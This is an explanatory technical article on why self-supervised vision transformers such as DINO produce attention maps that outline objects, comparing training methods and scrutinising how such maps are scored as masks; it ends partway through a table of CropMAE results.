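# Object segmentation in the attention maps of self-supervised and supervised vision transformers

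## Vision transformers, class-token attention and the ways of training them

A vision transformer, or ViT, is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors, which exchange information through an operation called attention. At each exchange, the network computes weights that set how much each vector draws on every other, and these weights can be laid over the image as a heat map. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) did this for a network they had trained on unlabelled photographs with a method they named DINO. The maps followed the outlines of the objects, including one as small as a flag. The same architecture trained in the ordinary way, on class labels, gave maps that fitted the objects poorly, especially in cluttered scenes. This result seems backwards, because only the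 second network was trained with labels that name the objects.

### Patches, tokens and layers

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, already the dominant architecture in language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image of H × W pixels into patches of P × P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. At the usual image size of 224 × 224 pixels, 16-pixel patches form a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a single learned linear map turns into a vector of fixed length called the patch token.

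The network adds a learned position vector to each patch token because attention by itself ignores order. At the start of training, these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network must learn from the data even that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1. The design builds in assumptions about images only when it cuts them into patches and when it resizes the position vectors for a different image size. It assumes nothing about objects or their edges.

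The network adds one more vector, the class token or [CLS], to the 196 patch tokens. It doesn't correspond to any part of the image, and its initial value is the same for every image. After the last layer, its state represents the whole image, and the training loss is usually computed from that state alone. The class token is more a convention than a necessity, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues got about the same accuracy by averaging the patch tokens instead, after changing the learning rate.

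All 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, the only step in which tokens exchange information, followed by a small network that transforms each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's existing vector, so the token's content builds up from layer to layer.

Most of the experiments on object masks use one of two model sizes, ViT-S or ViT-B. Both have 12 layers. ViT-S uses vectors of 384 numbers and has about 21 million parameters, while ViT-B uses vectors of 768 numbers and has about 85 million. A suffix gives the patch size, so ViT-S/8 is ViT-S with 8-pixel patches. It processes 785 tokens per image, compared with 197 for ViT-S/16, and runs at less than a fifth of the speed on the same hardware.

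### From the attention formula to the map

The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Three learned linear maps turn each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how well the two match. A softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The token then receives the average of all the values, taken with those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

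A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = AV

where d is the length of a query or key and the softmax runs over each row separately. The division by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores push the softmax to an extreme where the gradients nearly vanish and learning stalls. In both ViT-S and ViT-B d is 64, so the network divides every score by 8.

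For an image of 196 patches, A is a 197 × 197 matrix, and each row holds the weights that one token gives to all tokens. Take the row that belongs to the class token. Its entry for token j is

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

with q the class token's query and kⱼ the key of token j. One of the 197 entries is the weight that the class token gives to itself. Leave that one out, rescale the rest to sum to one, fold them back into the 14 × 14 grid, and the result is the attention map. It takes no further training and no extra computation, because the network has to calculate these numbers anyway.

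Each layer runs this operation in several parallel heads, each with its own learned maps for queries, keys and values. ViT-S has six heads per layer, so it produces 72 attention maps for every image. ViT-B has twelve per layer and produces 144. Caron and colleagues showed maps from the last layer, where different heads often attend to different objects or parts of objects. Some of their well-known pictures come from 480-pixel images with 8-pixel patches, which make a 60 × 60 grid. Part of the sharpness of these pictures comes from that fine grid rather than from the training.

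Attention weights are an imperfect measure of how much each image patch contributes to the class token. The class token receives each patch's value vector multiplied by its weight, so a patch with a large weight and a short value vector contributes little. By the last layer, a patch token also contains information from other patches, which the eleven earlier layers have mixed in.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues accounted for the mixing with attention rollout, which averages the weights over all heads in each layer and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. They applied it to a ViT trained with labels and found that it highlighted regions relevant to the classification. A supervised ViT had therefore yielded sensible-looking maps some months before DINO. But rollout maps and single-head maps from the last layer are different quantities, so the same model can have good maps of one kind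 and bad maps of the other.

### Training with labels

Supervised training usually uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. A linear layer turns the final class token into 1,000 scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the label. With a single correct class, this equals −log p, where p is the probability the network gives that class.

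*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) explains what this does inside the network. The loss is computed from the class token alone, and only the patch tokens vary from image to image as input. Whatever helps the classification must therefore travel from the patches to the class token through attention. This gives some reason, though a weak one, to expect the class token's attention to land on the object. The loss does not require the evidence that raises p to come from the object, or from all of it. A random crop can even remove the object while the label stays the same, as in Touvron and colleagues' example of a landscape labelled "cat" with a small cat in one corner.

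Their training recipe, DeiT, was also used for the supervised ViTs in the DINO paper. It includes label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class at 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other classes. It also includes Mixup, which blends two images and their labels; CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another; and random erasing, which blanks out part of an image. DINO uses none of these, and DeiT has no equivalent of DINO's cropping scheme. The DINO paper's comparison, which started the discussion, therefore changes much of the training as well as the use of labels.

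### Training without labels: DINO

DINO stands for self-distillation with no labels. In ordinary distillation, a student network learns to match the outputs of a trained teacher network, often a larger one. DINO starts without a trained teacher and builds one from the student during training.

At each step, the algorithm takes two large crops from one photograph, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, and several small ones (six or ten in many of the runs) at 96 × 96. Researchers call this scheme multi-crop. The algorithm also distorts the crops at random by shifting colours, blurring, or inverting the bright tones. The dividing line between large and small crops is adjustable, and in the paper's tests the best value was around 30 per cent of the image area.

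The student processes all the crops, while the teacher processes only the two large ones. Both are ViTs of the same design with different weights, and each passes its class token through a small additional network, the projection head. The head outputs K scores (65,536 by default), which a softmax turns into a probability distribution. One can think of the K outputs as classes that nobody has defined or named.

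The loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution for one crop and the student's distribution for another crop of the same photograph:

L = Σₓ Σₓ′ H(Pₜ(x), Pₛ(x′)), with H(a, b) = −Σₖ aₖ log bₖ

Here x ranges over the two large crops and x′ over all crops other than x. With six small crops, this gives 14 comparisons per photograph. In most of them, the student receives a small crop and must reproduce the teacher's output for a large one. For example, the student might receive a crop of a dog's ear and have to match the distribution the teacher produced for the whole dog on a lawn.

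Gradient descent on this loss changes only the student. The teacher's weights follow by a moving average,

θₜ ← λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ

where θₛ and θₜ are the weights of student and teacher, and λ rises from 0.996 to 1 in the course of training. At the start, then, the teacher takes over 0.4 per cent of the student's weights at each step, and by the end almost nothing. Averaging over many past versions of a network tends to give a better network than any single version, and Caron and colleagues did find the teacher ahead of the student throughout training. When they used a plain copy of the current student as the teacher, training failed altogether, with accuracy at chance level.

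The two networks can agree on every image without learning anything if they always give the same output. Researchers call this collapse. In DINO, it can mean that one of the K outputs gets all the probability for every image, or that the probability is always spread evenly across all K outputs.

Centring and sharpening the teacher's output together prevent collapse. Centring subtracts a running average of the teacher's scores over many images, which lowers any score that is high for every image. On its own, this pushes the teacher towards giving every output the same probability. Sharpening counteracts this by dividing the scores by a small number, the temperature, before the softmax, which exaggerates the differences between the resulting probabilities. At the teacher's initial temperature of 0.04, two scores that differ by 0.1 become probabilities in a ratio of about 12 to 1, compared with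 2.7 to 1 at the student's temperature of 0.1.

Caron and colleagues checked that centring and sharpening are both necessary by splitting the loss into the entropy of the teacher's output (how spread out it is) and the divergence between teacher and student. When they removed either operation, the divergence went to zero, which indicates a constant output. The two kinds of collapse differed in entropy, which fell to zero without centring and rose to its maximum, log K, without sharpening.

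The loss compares lists of K numbers, each computed from a class token, and none of its terms refers to objects, outlines or pixels. It neither rewards an attention map for covering an object nor penalises it for covering the background, and the algorithm uses the maps only as part of running the network. If the maps trace objects, it is because doing so somehow helps make the outputs for different crops agree. Human choices still affect training, because people selected the photographs. ImageNet pictures mostly show one large thing near the middle, and two crops of such a picture are likely to have that thing in common.

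Supervised training and DINO's self-supervised training both use the class token and minimise a cross-entropy. The supervised target is one of 1,000 labels, while DINO's target is a distribution over 65,536 outputs with no predefined labels, produced by a more slowly updated copy of the network. The supervised network is more accurate at ImageNet classification, where ViT-S reaches 79.8 per cent when trained with labels, compared with 77.0 per cent for a linear classifier on top of the frozen DINO version.

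### The other training objectives

DINO is built mostly from existing components, and researchers have since compared its attention maps with those of related methods and of some quite different ones.

*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, a contrastive method. MoCo trains a network to produce similar vectors for two crops of the same photograph, and to make these differ from the vectors of other photographs, which are stored in a long queue. A moving-average copy of the network computes the vectors in the queue, and DINO's teacher is based on this use of a moving-average copy.

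*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which trains a network without comparing an image with other photographs. The network, with a small predictor on top, learns to predict the vector that a second network produces for another view of the same image. The second network's weights are a moving average of the first's.

*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduced SwAV, which sorts views into clusters and predicts one view's cluster assignment from another view of the same image. It prevents collapse by spreading each batch of images evenly over the clusters. The paper also introduced multi-crop.

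*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces MAE, which hides 75 per cent of an image's patches and runs the ViT only on the rest. A small second network, used only during training, reconstructs the pixels of the hidden patches, and the loss measures errors on those patches alone.

*BEiT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) hides about 40 per cent of the patches, in blocks, and predicts for each hidden patch one of 8,192 codes from a separately trained image tokenizer. Bao, Dong and colleagues chose codes over pixels because they expected pixel targets to waste the network's capacity on fine detail and on relations between nearby pixels.

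*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which trains on 400 million images paired with text and learns to match each image with its own caption among many. This training needs no fixed list of classes, but it relies on text written by people as well as on images.

MoCo, BYOL and SwAV were first used with convolutional networks, the older standard in computer vision. Caron and colleagues retrained all three on ViT-S to compare the methods on the same architecture. In *Teaching Matters* (2022), Walmer, Suri and colleagues compared six differently trained ViTs and sorted the training methods into three families: explicit supervision (class labels and CLIP), contrastive (DINO and MoCo) and reconstruction (MAE and BEiT). DINO fits the contrastive label only loosely, because it doesn't contrast an image with other images.

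Class-token attention maps are hardest to interpret for the third family. In MAE and BEiT, the loss applies to hidden patches and the class token is little more than a placeholder, so training shapes its attention at most indirectly, through what other tokens draw from it. In DINO and in supervised training, the loss depends on the image only through the class token's attention. The same map can be computed for all of these networks, but a poor one from MAE or BEiT is weak evidence about what the patch tokens contain. Bao and colleagues report that BEiT's self-attention also separates semantic regions and object boundaries without any human annotation.

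## How attention maps are scored as object masks

It is easy to read too much into pictures of attention maps, so Caron and colleagues also scored the maps numerically. They turned each map into a mask and measured its overlap with hand-drawn object outlines from the validation set of PASCAL VOC 2012. In this public collection of photographs, annotators marked the pixels belonging to 20 kinds of object, such as dogs, buses and bottles.

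### The 2021 test

The test uses the class token's attention in the last layer, which gives one map per head. Each head's mask consists of its most heavily weighted patches, added in descending order until they hold 60 per cent of the total weight. All other patches count as background. ViT-S has six heads, so it produces six masks per photograph. Caron and colleagues show the best head for each model.

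The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU), compares the attention mask M with the annotators' mask G:

J = |M ∩ G| / |M ∪ G|

The Jaccard index is the area that both the attention mask and the ground-truth mask cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and papers usually multiply it by 100. The score is lower if the attention mask misses part of the object or includes background.

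| Training | 16-pixel patches (ViT-S/16) | 8-pixel patches (ViT-S/8) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| With labels | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |

Even an untrained network scores 22, because a mask that covers much of the photograph will overlap with whatever is in it. Training on labels raises the score only slightly, by 5.3 points for ViT-S/16 and 1.9 for ViT-S/8, while DINO raises it by 23.9 and 22.9. The DINO masks are still rough. At a score of 45.9, the attention mask and the true object mask together cover more than twice the area they share.

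Smaller patches do not raise the scores. DINO loses about a point with them, and the supervised network loses 3.6.

### An example with 16 patches

Suppose a photograph has 16 patches, of which 4 are the object. One head gives the object patches weights of 0.15, 0.15, 0.14 and 0.12, gives 0.06 to one background patch, and spreads the remaining 0.38 evenly over the other 11. The object patches hold 0.56 of the weight, which is below the 0.60 threshold, so the mask also includes the next heaviest patch. The mask then has five patches, four of them on the object, and scores 4/5 = 0.80.

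A flat map gives every patch a weight of 1/16, or 0.0625. Nine patches hold 0.5625 of the total and ten hold 0.625, so the mask keeps ten. The choice of patches is arbitrary because the weights are equal, and on average 2.5 of the ten will lie on the object. The two masks together cover 10 + 4 − 2.5 = 11.5 patches, so the score is about 2.5/11.5, or 0.22. This is close to the untrained networks' score, but the match is partly coincidence, since the chance score depends on how much of the image the object fills.

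The same calculation for a few other maps, and for a threshold of 80 per cent, gives these scores:

| How the weight is distributed | Score at 60% | Score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The focused map above | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Evenly over all 16 patches | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Evenly over the 4 object patches, none elsewhere | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 65% on one object patch, the rest even | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half on one background patch, half evenly over the object | 0.20 | 0.60 |

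A map with 65 per cent of its weight on a single object patch still scores hardly more than a flat map. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the attention went to the background or to one small part of the object.

### Sixty or eighty per cent?

The DINO paper reports the same three ViT-S/16 scores, 22.0, 27.3 and 45.9, for a threshold of 60 per cent in the main text and 80 per cent in an appendix. Such a change would barely affect the score of a flat map, but it should affect that of a map with real structure, so 45.9 is very unlikely to be right for both thresholds. One of the two stated thresholds is probably a mistake.

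The released code doesn't show which. Facebook's *visualize attention* script, which draws the masks, drops the patches with the least attention for as long as their combined attention stays within the share to be dropped, as in the example. But the script has no default threshold, so the user has to supply one, and it doesn't score the masks.

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* with a threshold of 90 per cent. DeiT-S, which is ViT-S/16 with the DeiT training recipe, scored 22.0 with random weights and 29.2 after training on labels. The supervised score therefore seems to depend little on the threshold. The 18.6-point gap between supervised training and DINO is real at whichever threshold produced it, but it may be different at others, and their table has no DINO score to show by how much.

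### Choices that affect the gap

Picking the best head requires the annotators' mask, so someone with only the network and a photograph would not know which of the six maps to choose. Picking the best also raises scores by chance. In the 16-patch example, a random mask of ten patches scores 0.22 on average, but the best of six independent random masks averages about 0.34. This helps bad maps as well as good ones, so it may narrow the gap between them.

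It also matters how often the scorer chooses a head. Caron and colleagues do not specify whether they used one head for the whole collection or chose again for each photograph. *evaluate_segmentation.py*, a scoring script that appears to belong to the study by Naseer and colleagues (it has an option for the extra "shape token" they introduced), picks the best head separately for each object class in each photograph. Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, instead used the one head that did best over an entire dataset. Different DINO heads often attend to different objects, so choosing again each time probably helps DINO more than a fixed head would. But it also lets poor maps score higher by chance, and without scores under both rules, it is hard to know whether the benefit to DINO is larger.

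Scoring only the last layer, which has six of the 72 attention maps in a ViT-S, may put the supervised network at a disadvantage. If label training produces good maps in the middle layers and poor ones at the end, searching every layer would narrow the gap. If the supervised maps are poor throughout, the search would change little, except that having twelve times as many maps would make a lucky match more likely.

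Each head also yields only one foreground mask, which doesn't separate one object from another. A photograph might show a horse and a rider of equal size. If the scorer merges them into one foreground, a head that covers both gets 1 and a head that covers only the horse gets 0.5. If the scorer treats them separately and picks a head for each, as *evaluate_segmentation.py* does, a head that covers both gets 0.5 on each object, while two heads that each cover a different one get 1 each. Separate scoring would therefore tend to widen DINO's lead and merged scoring to reduce it, at least in photographs without a single centred subject.

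Keeping a fixed share of the weight is perhaps the oddest choice, because it ignores the size of the object. If a map spreads all its weight evenly over a large object, keeping 60 per cent of the weight keeps only 60 per cent of the object, so this ideal map scores about 0.6. With only four object patches, rounding raises the score to 0.75. For a very small object, the mask will extend beyond it unless the head puts most of its weight on a handful of patches.

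The threshold's effect on the gap depends on why the supervised maps score badly. A dog's face may be enough for classification, and a head that concentrates on the face would score low at either threshold. But if one background patch holds half the weight, raising the threshold from 60 to 80 per cent can lift the score from 0.20 to 0.60, as in the table. In that case, a few patches could account for much of the supervised network's deficit, and the rest of the map could match the object reasonably well.

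### LOST and CorLoc

Siméoni and colleagues looked for objects without using the class token at all. Their method, LOST, compares the patches of one image with each other, using the patches' keys from the last attention layer, with the keys from all heads joined into one long vector per patch. It connects two patches p and q if the dot product of their vectors is zero or more, and counts the connections of each patch:

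dₚ = number of patches q with fₚ·f_q ≥ 0

The patch with the fewest connections becomes the seed. This assumes that patches of an object resemble each other more than they resemble the background, and that the object covers less of the image than the background does. In the 16-patch photograph, if each patch connects only to patches of its own kind, including itself, an object patch has 4 connections and a background patch has 12, so the seed is an object patch. If the object filled 12 patches, the seed would be a background patch. Siméoni and colleagues acknowledge this failure for objects that cover most of the image.

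A single seed tends to miss parts of the object, so LOST adds more seeds. It takes them from the patches with the fewest connections, typically the lowest 100, keeping those that match the original seed. The mask consists of every patch whose dot products with all these seeds sum to zero or more. LOST then keeps the connected region around the original seed and draws the tightest box around that region. According to *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs* (2023), a survey of such methods, a related method called MaskDistill instead chooses its seeds from the class token's attention maps in the last layer.

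The usual score for these boxes is CorLoc (correct localisation), the percentage of images in which the predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with at least one box drawn by annotators. LOST with a DINO ViT-S/16 scores 61.9 on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 64.0 on VOC 2012. Siméoni and colleagues compared it with a baseline they named DINO-seg, which draws its box from the same network's attention map and scores 45.8 and 46.2 on the same two datasets.

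Both methods use the same frozen network, so its patch vectors evidently contain more information about the object's location than this baseline extracts from the attention map. But the baseline is crude. It keeps a fixed share of the patches, the 60 per cent with the highest attention weights, and draws a box around the largest connected region. In the 16-patch example, it would keep about ten patches for an object that covers four. Some of the 16-point difference may therefore come from this rule rather than from the attention.

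LOST does much worse on convolutional networks. With a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, it scores 33.5 after training with labels and 36.8 after DINO training. Siméoni and colleagues didn't include a supervised ViT in their comparison of networks, so we can't tell from these scores how training with labels affects a ViT.

### Point-in-Box

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, use a simpler check. They compare the final vector of each patch, x, with the final class token, q, by the cosine of the angle between them:

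S = x·q / (‖x‖ ‖q‖)

The score given to each patch is called its Patch Score. Point-in-Box is the percentage of images in which the patch with the highest Patch Score lies inside the annotators' box around the object. The images are those in the ImageNet validation set that have a single annotated object.

Patch Scores compare output vectors, so they are not attention weights, which determine how much the class token takes in from each patch. Point-in-Box also considers only the top-scoring patch, so a network can get full marks for an image if that patch is on the dog's nose, even if the next fifty are on the lawn. Since a box includes some background at its corners, a hit doesn't guarantee that the patch is on the object. A random patch would hit with a probability equal to the box's share of the image, which can be large for ImageNet's big subjects.

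On this measure, the gap between the two kinds of training shrinks to under 3 points. Shi and colleagues report 42.7 for a supervised ViT and 45.3 for DINO (44.5 in another of their tables). When they used Patch Scores to produce whole masks for VOC 2012, the gap was over 18 points, with 29.5 for the supervised ViT-S/16 and 47.7 for DINO. Perhaps DINO's single best patch is often misplaced while the overall pattern still follows the object.

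### Why the numbers do not transfer

The DINO ViT-S/16 scores 45.9 in the attention test on VOC 2012 and 45.8 as DINO-seg on VOC 2007, but the similarity is a coincidence because the scores measure different things. The first is a Jaccard score, which averages the overlap between masks across images. The second is CorLoc, the percentage of boxes whose IoU passes 0.5, so raising a box's IoU from 0.49 to 0.51 takes it from no credit to full credit.

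Small differences in procedure can affect the score as much as a different index. In the 16-patch example, keeping 60 per cent of the patches, rather than the patches that hold 60 per cent of the weight, caps the score at 4/10 even if the head finds the object perfectly, while a flat map still gets 0.22. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) used this rule, which helps explain why it reports a score of 27.0 for DINO ViT-S/8 where Caron and colleagues report 44.7.

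The gap between supervised and self-supervised models also depends on how the mask is produced. Caron and colleagues ran a video test in which the algorithm receives the outlines of the objects in the first frame and carries them forward by matching patch tokens between frames. The average Jaccard index was 63.9 for a supervised ViT-S/8 and 66.6 for DINO, a gap of 2.7 points, compared with 21.0 in the attention test with the same index and architecture. A person has already marked the object in the video test, so the patch tokens only have to be consistent from frame to frame, whereas the attention test requires the class token's weights to single out the object.

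## The view that training without labels produces the masks

The simplest explanation for the gap in the attention test is that the labels cause it. Caron and colleagues begin their paper from a suspicion of this kind. Transformers had succeeded in language by learning from all the words of a text, whereas in vision people had mostly trained them on one label per image. Perhaps that was why they had so far offered little that convolutional networks did not. Applied to the masks, the argument has four steps:

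1. A class label reduces everything in a photograph to one concept from a fixed list.
2. A network that must give matching outputs for two crops of a photograph does best if its output depends on what the crops have in common.
3. What the crops have in common is usually the object.
4. The class token gets its information about the image through attention, so training moves its attention onto the object.

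Caron and colleagues state step 1 in almost the same words. They write only one thing about the crops, that multi-crop encourages "local-to-global" correspondences. They don't say that the crops share the object, so step 3 is a natural addition to their argument.

A little geometry supports it. Suppose a large crop has the same shape as the photograph and covers at least 30 per cent of its area. Its sides are then at least √0.3, or 55 per cent, as long as the photograph's. A crop with sides longer than half the photograph's covers the centre wherever it falls, so two large crops always share the centre, which is where ImageNet's subjects tend to be. The small crops can cover as little as 5 per cent of the area. If the object is a centred square that fills a quarter of a square photograph, even a crop of that size, placed at random, touches the object about 87 per cent of the time. (Real crops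 vary somewhat in shape, so these figures are approximate.)

But crops share background too. Most crops of a dog on a lawn contain grass, and a network could make its outputs agree by responding to the grass. Colour distortion makes this harder. So do the safeguards against collapse, which push the network towards different outputs for different photographs, because many photographs contain grass and it does little to distinguish them. For step 3 to work, the object has to identify the photograph better than its surroundings do. That is plausible for ImageNet, but it is an assumption about the pictures and doesn't follow from the loss.

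Step 1 is weaker than it sounds. A label drawn from 1,000 equally common classes carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information, while DINO's 65,536 outputs allow a target of up to 16 bits. But the label's information is about the object. A photo of a dog on a lawn is labeled "dog", so it is just as reasonable to expect labels to draw attention to the object more directly than crop matching does.

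A better version of the argument is that DINO's training makes every part of an object useful. A network can often recognise a dog from its face alone, but a DINO student may receive a crop of only a hind leg and still has to match the teacher's output for the whole dog. This would explain why DINO's maps cover more of the object. Yet supervised training also uses random crops, and a crop of the hind leg still has the label "dog". The two kinds of training differ here in degree, and it isn't obvious that the difference is large enough to account for 18.6 points.

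### Removing DINO's ingredients

If the masks come from matching small crops with large ones, they should get worse without the small crops. Caron and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They scored the attention masks of four ViT-S/16 models, one trained with DINO on large crops only and the others with the older methods MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV. The table lists these scores with each method's training components and its nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet.

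| Training | Small crops | Moving-average teacher | Loss | Mask score | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | yes | yes | sharpened cross-entropy | 45.9 | 72.8 |
| DINO, large crops only | no | yes | sharpened cross-entropy | 45.1 | 67.9 |
| MoCo-v2 | no | yes | contrastive | 46.3 | 62.0 |
| BYOL | no | yes | squared error | 47.8 | 66.6 |
| SwAV | yes | no | cross-entropy on balanced clusters | 46.8 | 64.7 |

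The ingredients and accuracies come from the paper's main comparison, in which every model trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data). Caron and colleagues don't specify how long the models scored on masks were trained, or whether the SwAV model among them used small crops. It probably did, since small crops are a standard part of SwAV.

Small crops make almost no difference to the masks. DINO loses 0.8 points without them, and BYOL and MoCo-v2, which also lack them, both score above the full DINO. The sharpened cross-entropy loss isn't necessary either. BYOL, which has the highest score, minimises the squared distance between two normalised vectors, and MoCo-v2 uses a contrastive loss.

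SwAV has no moving-average teacher, and its masks score 46.8. DINO collapses when a copy of the current student replaces its teacher, but SwAV guards against collapse by balancing its clusters.

All five scores lie within 2.7 points of each other, and the lowest is 17.8 points above the supervised network's 27.3. The order of the five probably means little, because the table has one score per method and no repeated runs, but the gap to the supervised network is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

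So no single ingredient of DINO is necessary for the masks. But every method in the table has either a moving-average teacher or small crops, so perhaps a network needs at least one of the two.

These scores also contradict a common statement about DINO. Yu and colleagues, in their paper on CRATE, a redesigned transformer, write that segmentation in a ViT "emerges only when applying DINO", and cite the DINO paper for it. But Caron and colleagues write in the introduction to that paper that the masks seem to be common to self-supervised methods, and the results in their appendix support this. Yu and colleagues also call it unclear whether every component of DINO is essential. Caron and colleagues had answered most of that question for the masks two years earlier, in the same appendix. The error doesn't affect the experiments with CRATE, but it makes the masks seem to depend on one complicated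 training method, when four quite different methods give about the same result.

### Nearest-neighbour accuracy follows a different pattern

The ingredients do matter for results on the nearest-neighbour test. In this test, Caron and colleagues freeze the network and store the final class-token vector of every training image. They classify a new image by finding the 20 stored vectors most similar to its own and taking a vote of their class labels, weighted by similarity. The test involves no further training, so it measures how well the vectors already group images by class.

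The full DINO reaches 72.8 per cent on this test, and the other four models range from 62.0 to 67.9. Dropping the small crops lowers DINO's score by 4.9 points here, but lowers its mask score by only 0.8. Replacing the cross-entropy alone with a squared error lowers the score on this test by 20.2 points. Caron and colleagues don't give a mask score for that variant, but BYOL uses a squared error and its masks are evidently no worse for it.

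Small crops raise the accuracy of MoCo-v2 from 62.0 to 65.4 and that of SwAV from 60.5 to 64.7, but they lower BYOL's from 66.6 to 59.8. Caron and colleagues tried other learning rates, weight decays and numbers of crops for BYOL, but its accuracy either declined after a promising start or stayed low throughout.

In these models, how closely the class token's attention follows the object is not linked to classification accuracy. BYOL has the highest mask score of the five self-supervised models but middling accuracy, while DINO has the highest accuracy and the second-lowest mask score. The supervised network classifies better than all five, but its masks are poor. Whatever makes DINO's class token good for classification is therefore not what makes its attention follow objects, and an explanation of the masks has to rest on something all five models share.

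### Later methods without a teacher or small crops

Two more recent methods remove further parts of DINO. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) set out to replace the usual safeguards against collapse with a single term in the loss. Their network still learns to give matching vectors for different crops of an image, but the added term pushes the vectors of all images towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. The algorithm projects the vectors onto many random lines and penalises any departure from a bell curve along each line. A collapsed network would incur a large penalty because it puts all its vectors at one point.

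LeJEPA has no teacher or predictor and doesn't block gradients on either side of the comparison. Balestriero and LeCun nevertheless report that its class-token attention, when thresholded, separates objects from the background and tracks them across video frames. They show example images but don't score the masks, so it is hard to tell whether LeJEPA would score near 46 or well below.

LeJEPA doesn't rule out this explanation either. It uses two large and six small crops, much like DINO, and Balestriero and LeCun average the encoder's weights during training. They find that this averaging isn't needed to prevent collapse and improves ViTs only slightly. Still, the method is closer to SwAV, which uses small crops but no teacher, than to a network with neither.

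In *ViTAMINS Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers with Synthetic Hard Negatives*, Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues (2026) ask whether the attention maps are exclusive to self-distillation. Their method is contrastive and, like MoCo, compares each image with a queue of stored vectors. Their queue holds 4,096. To make the comparison harder, the method creates 768 artificial vectors by mixing or slightly shifting the 256 stored vectors most similar to the current image's. It uses no small crops, centring or sharpening, but keeps a moving-average copy of the network.

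Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that contrastive training also produces the maps. In their pictures, all the methods they compare separate foreground from background, and their own method does so with the sharpest outlines. MoCo-v2's score of 46.3 had already supported the conclusion about contrastive training in 2021. The claim about sharper outlines is new, but they support both claims only with pictures.

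ViTAMINS, a contrastive method, reaches a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 71.0 per cent with a ViT-S/16, compared with 66.5 per cent for a run of DINO without small crops in the same paper. The full DINO reaches 72.8 per cent, so a contrastive method can come within two points of it. Nearest-neighbour accuracy therefore doesn't depend on DINO's particular set of training details, although it does depend on how a model is trained.

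The video results are harder to explain. In the test that carries object outlines from frame to frame, ViTAMINS has an average Jaccard index of 44.1 and the same group's DINO run has 40.3. The published DINO ViT-S/16, which trained for longer and with small crops, has 60.2, about 20 points more than that run. Yet DINO's attention masks barely changed when Caron and colleagues removed the small crops. Either patch tokens depend on small crops and long training much more than the class token's attention does, or the two groups ran the video test differently.

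### Masks from reconstruction

Every method so far trains a network to make its outputs for different crops agree. *Siamese Masked Autoencoders* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a ViT without this requirement. Its method, SiamMAE, takes two frames from a video and hides 95 per cent of the patches in the later one. The same encoder processes each frame separately, and a decoder then reconstructs the pixels of the hidden patches using the complete earlier frame. SiamMAE also uses no moving-average teacher or small crops, so it can help test whether the masks depend on these features of training, a question the other methods leave open.

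Although the loss doesn't act on the class token, Gupta and colleagues show last-layer class-token maps that follow the outlines of a sheep, three baseball players and a bird in a cluttered scene. The evidence is again a set of pictures, each from a single head. The maps come from 720-pixel images with 8-pixel patches, so they have at least 90 patches along each side, an even finer grid than in DINO's well-known pictures.

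If these maps are typical, they are a problem for step 4, in which the loss moves the class token's attention onto the object, because here the class token has no task of its own. Its map is probably a by-product of how the network groups patches. If training gives the patches of a sheep similar keys, any query that matches one of them will match most of the others, and the map will outline the sheep even if the class token was never trained to attend to it.

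Gupta and colleagues attribute the maps to motion, since the patches of an object move together from one frame to the next. In *Efficient Image Pre-Training with Siamese Cropped Masked Autoencoders* (2024), Eymaël, Vandeghen and colleagues tested this by replacing the two frames with two crops of a still image, the second taken from inside the first. In the best version of their method, CropMAE, the network receives the whole first crop and 2 of the second crop's 196 patches. It has to work out where the second crop belongs in the first and fill in the missing patches. Judging by the pictures, the resulting class-token maps also follow object boundaries, so motion isn't necessary.

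Eymaël and colleagues also varied how they chose the crops, and scored each version on the same video test:

| Complete crop and hidden crop | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Identical | 35.8 |
| Complete crop lies inside the hidden one | 53.8 |
| Two independent crops | 57.2 |
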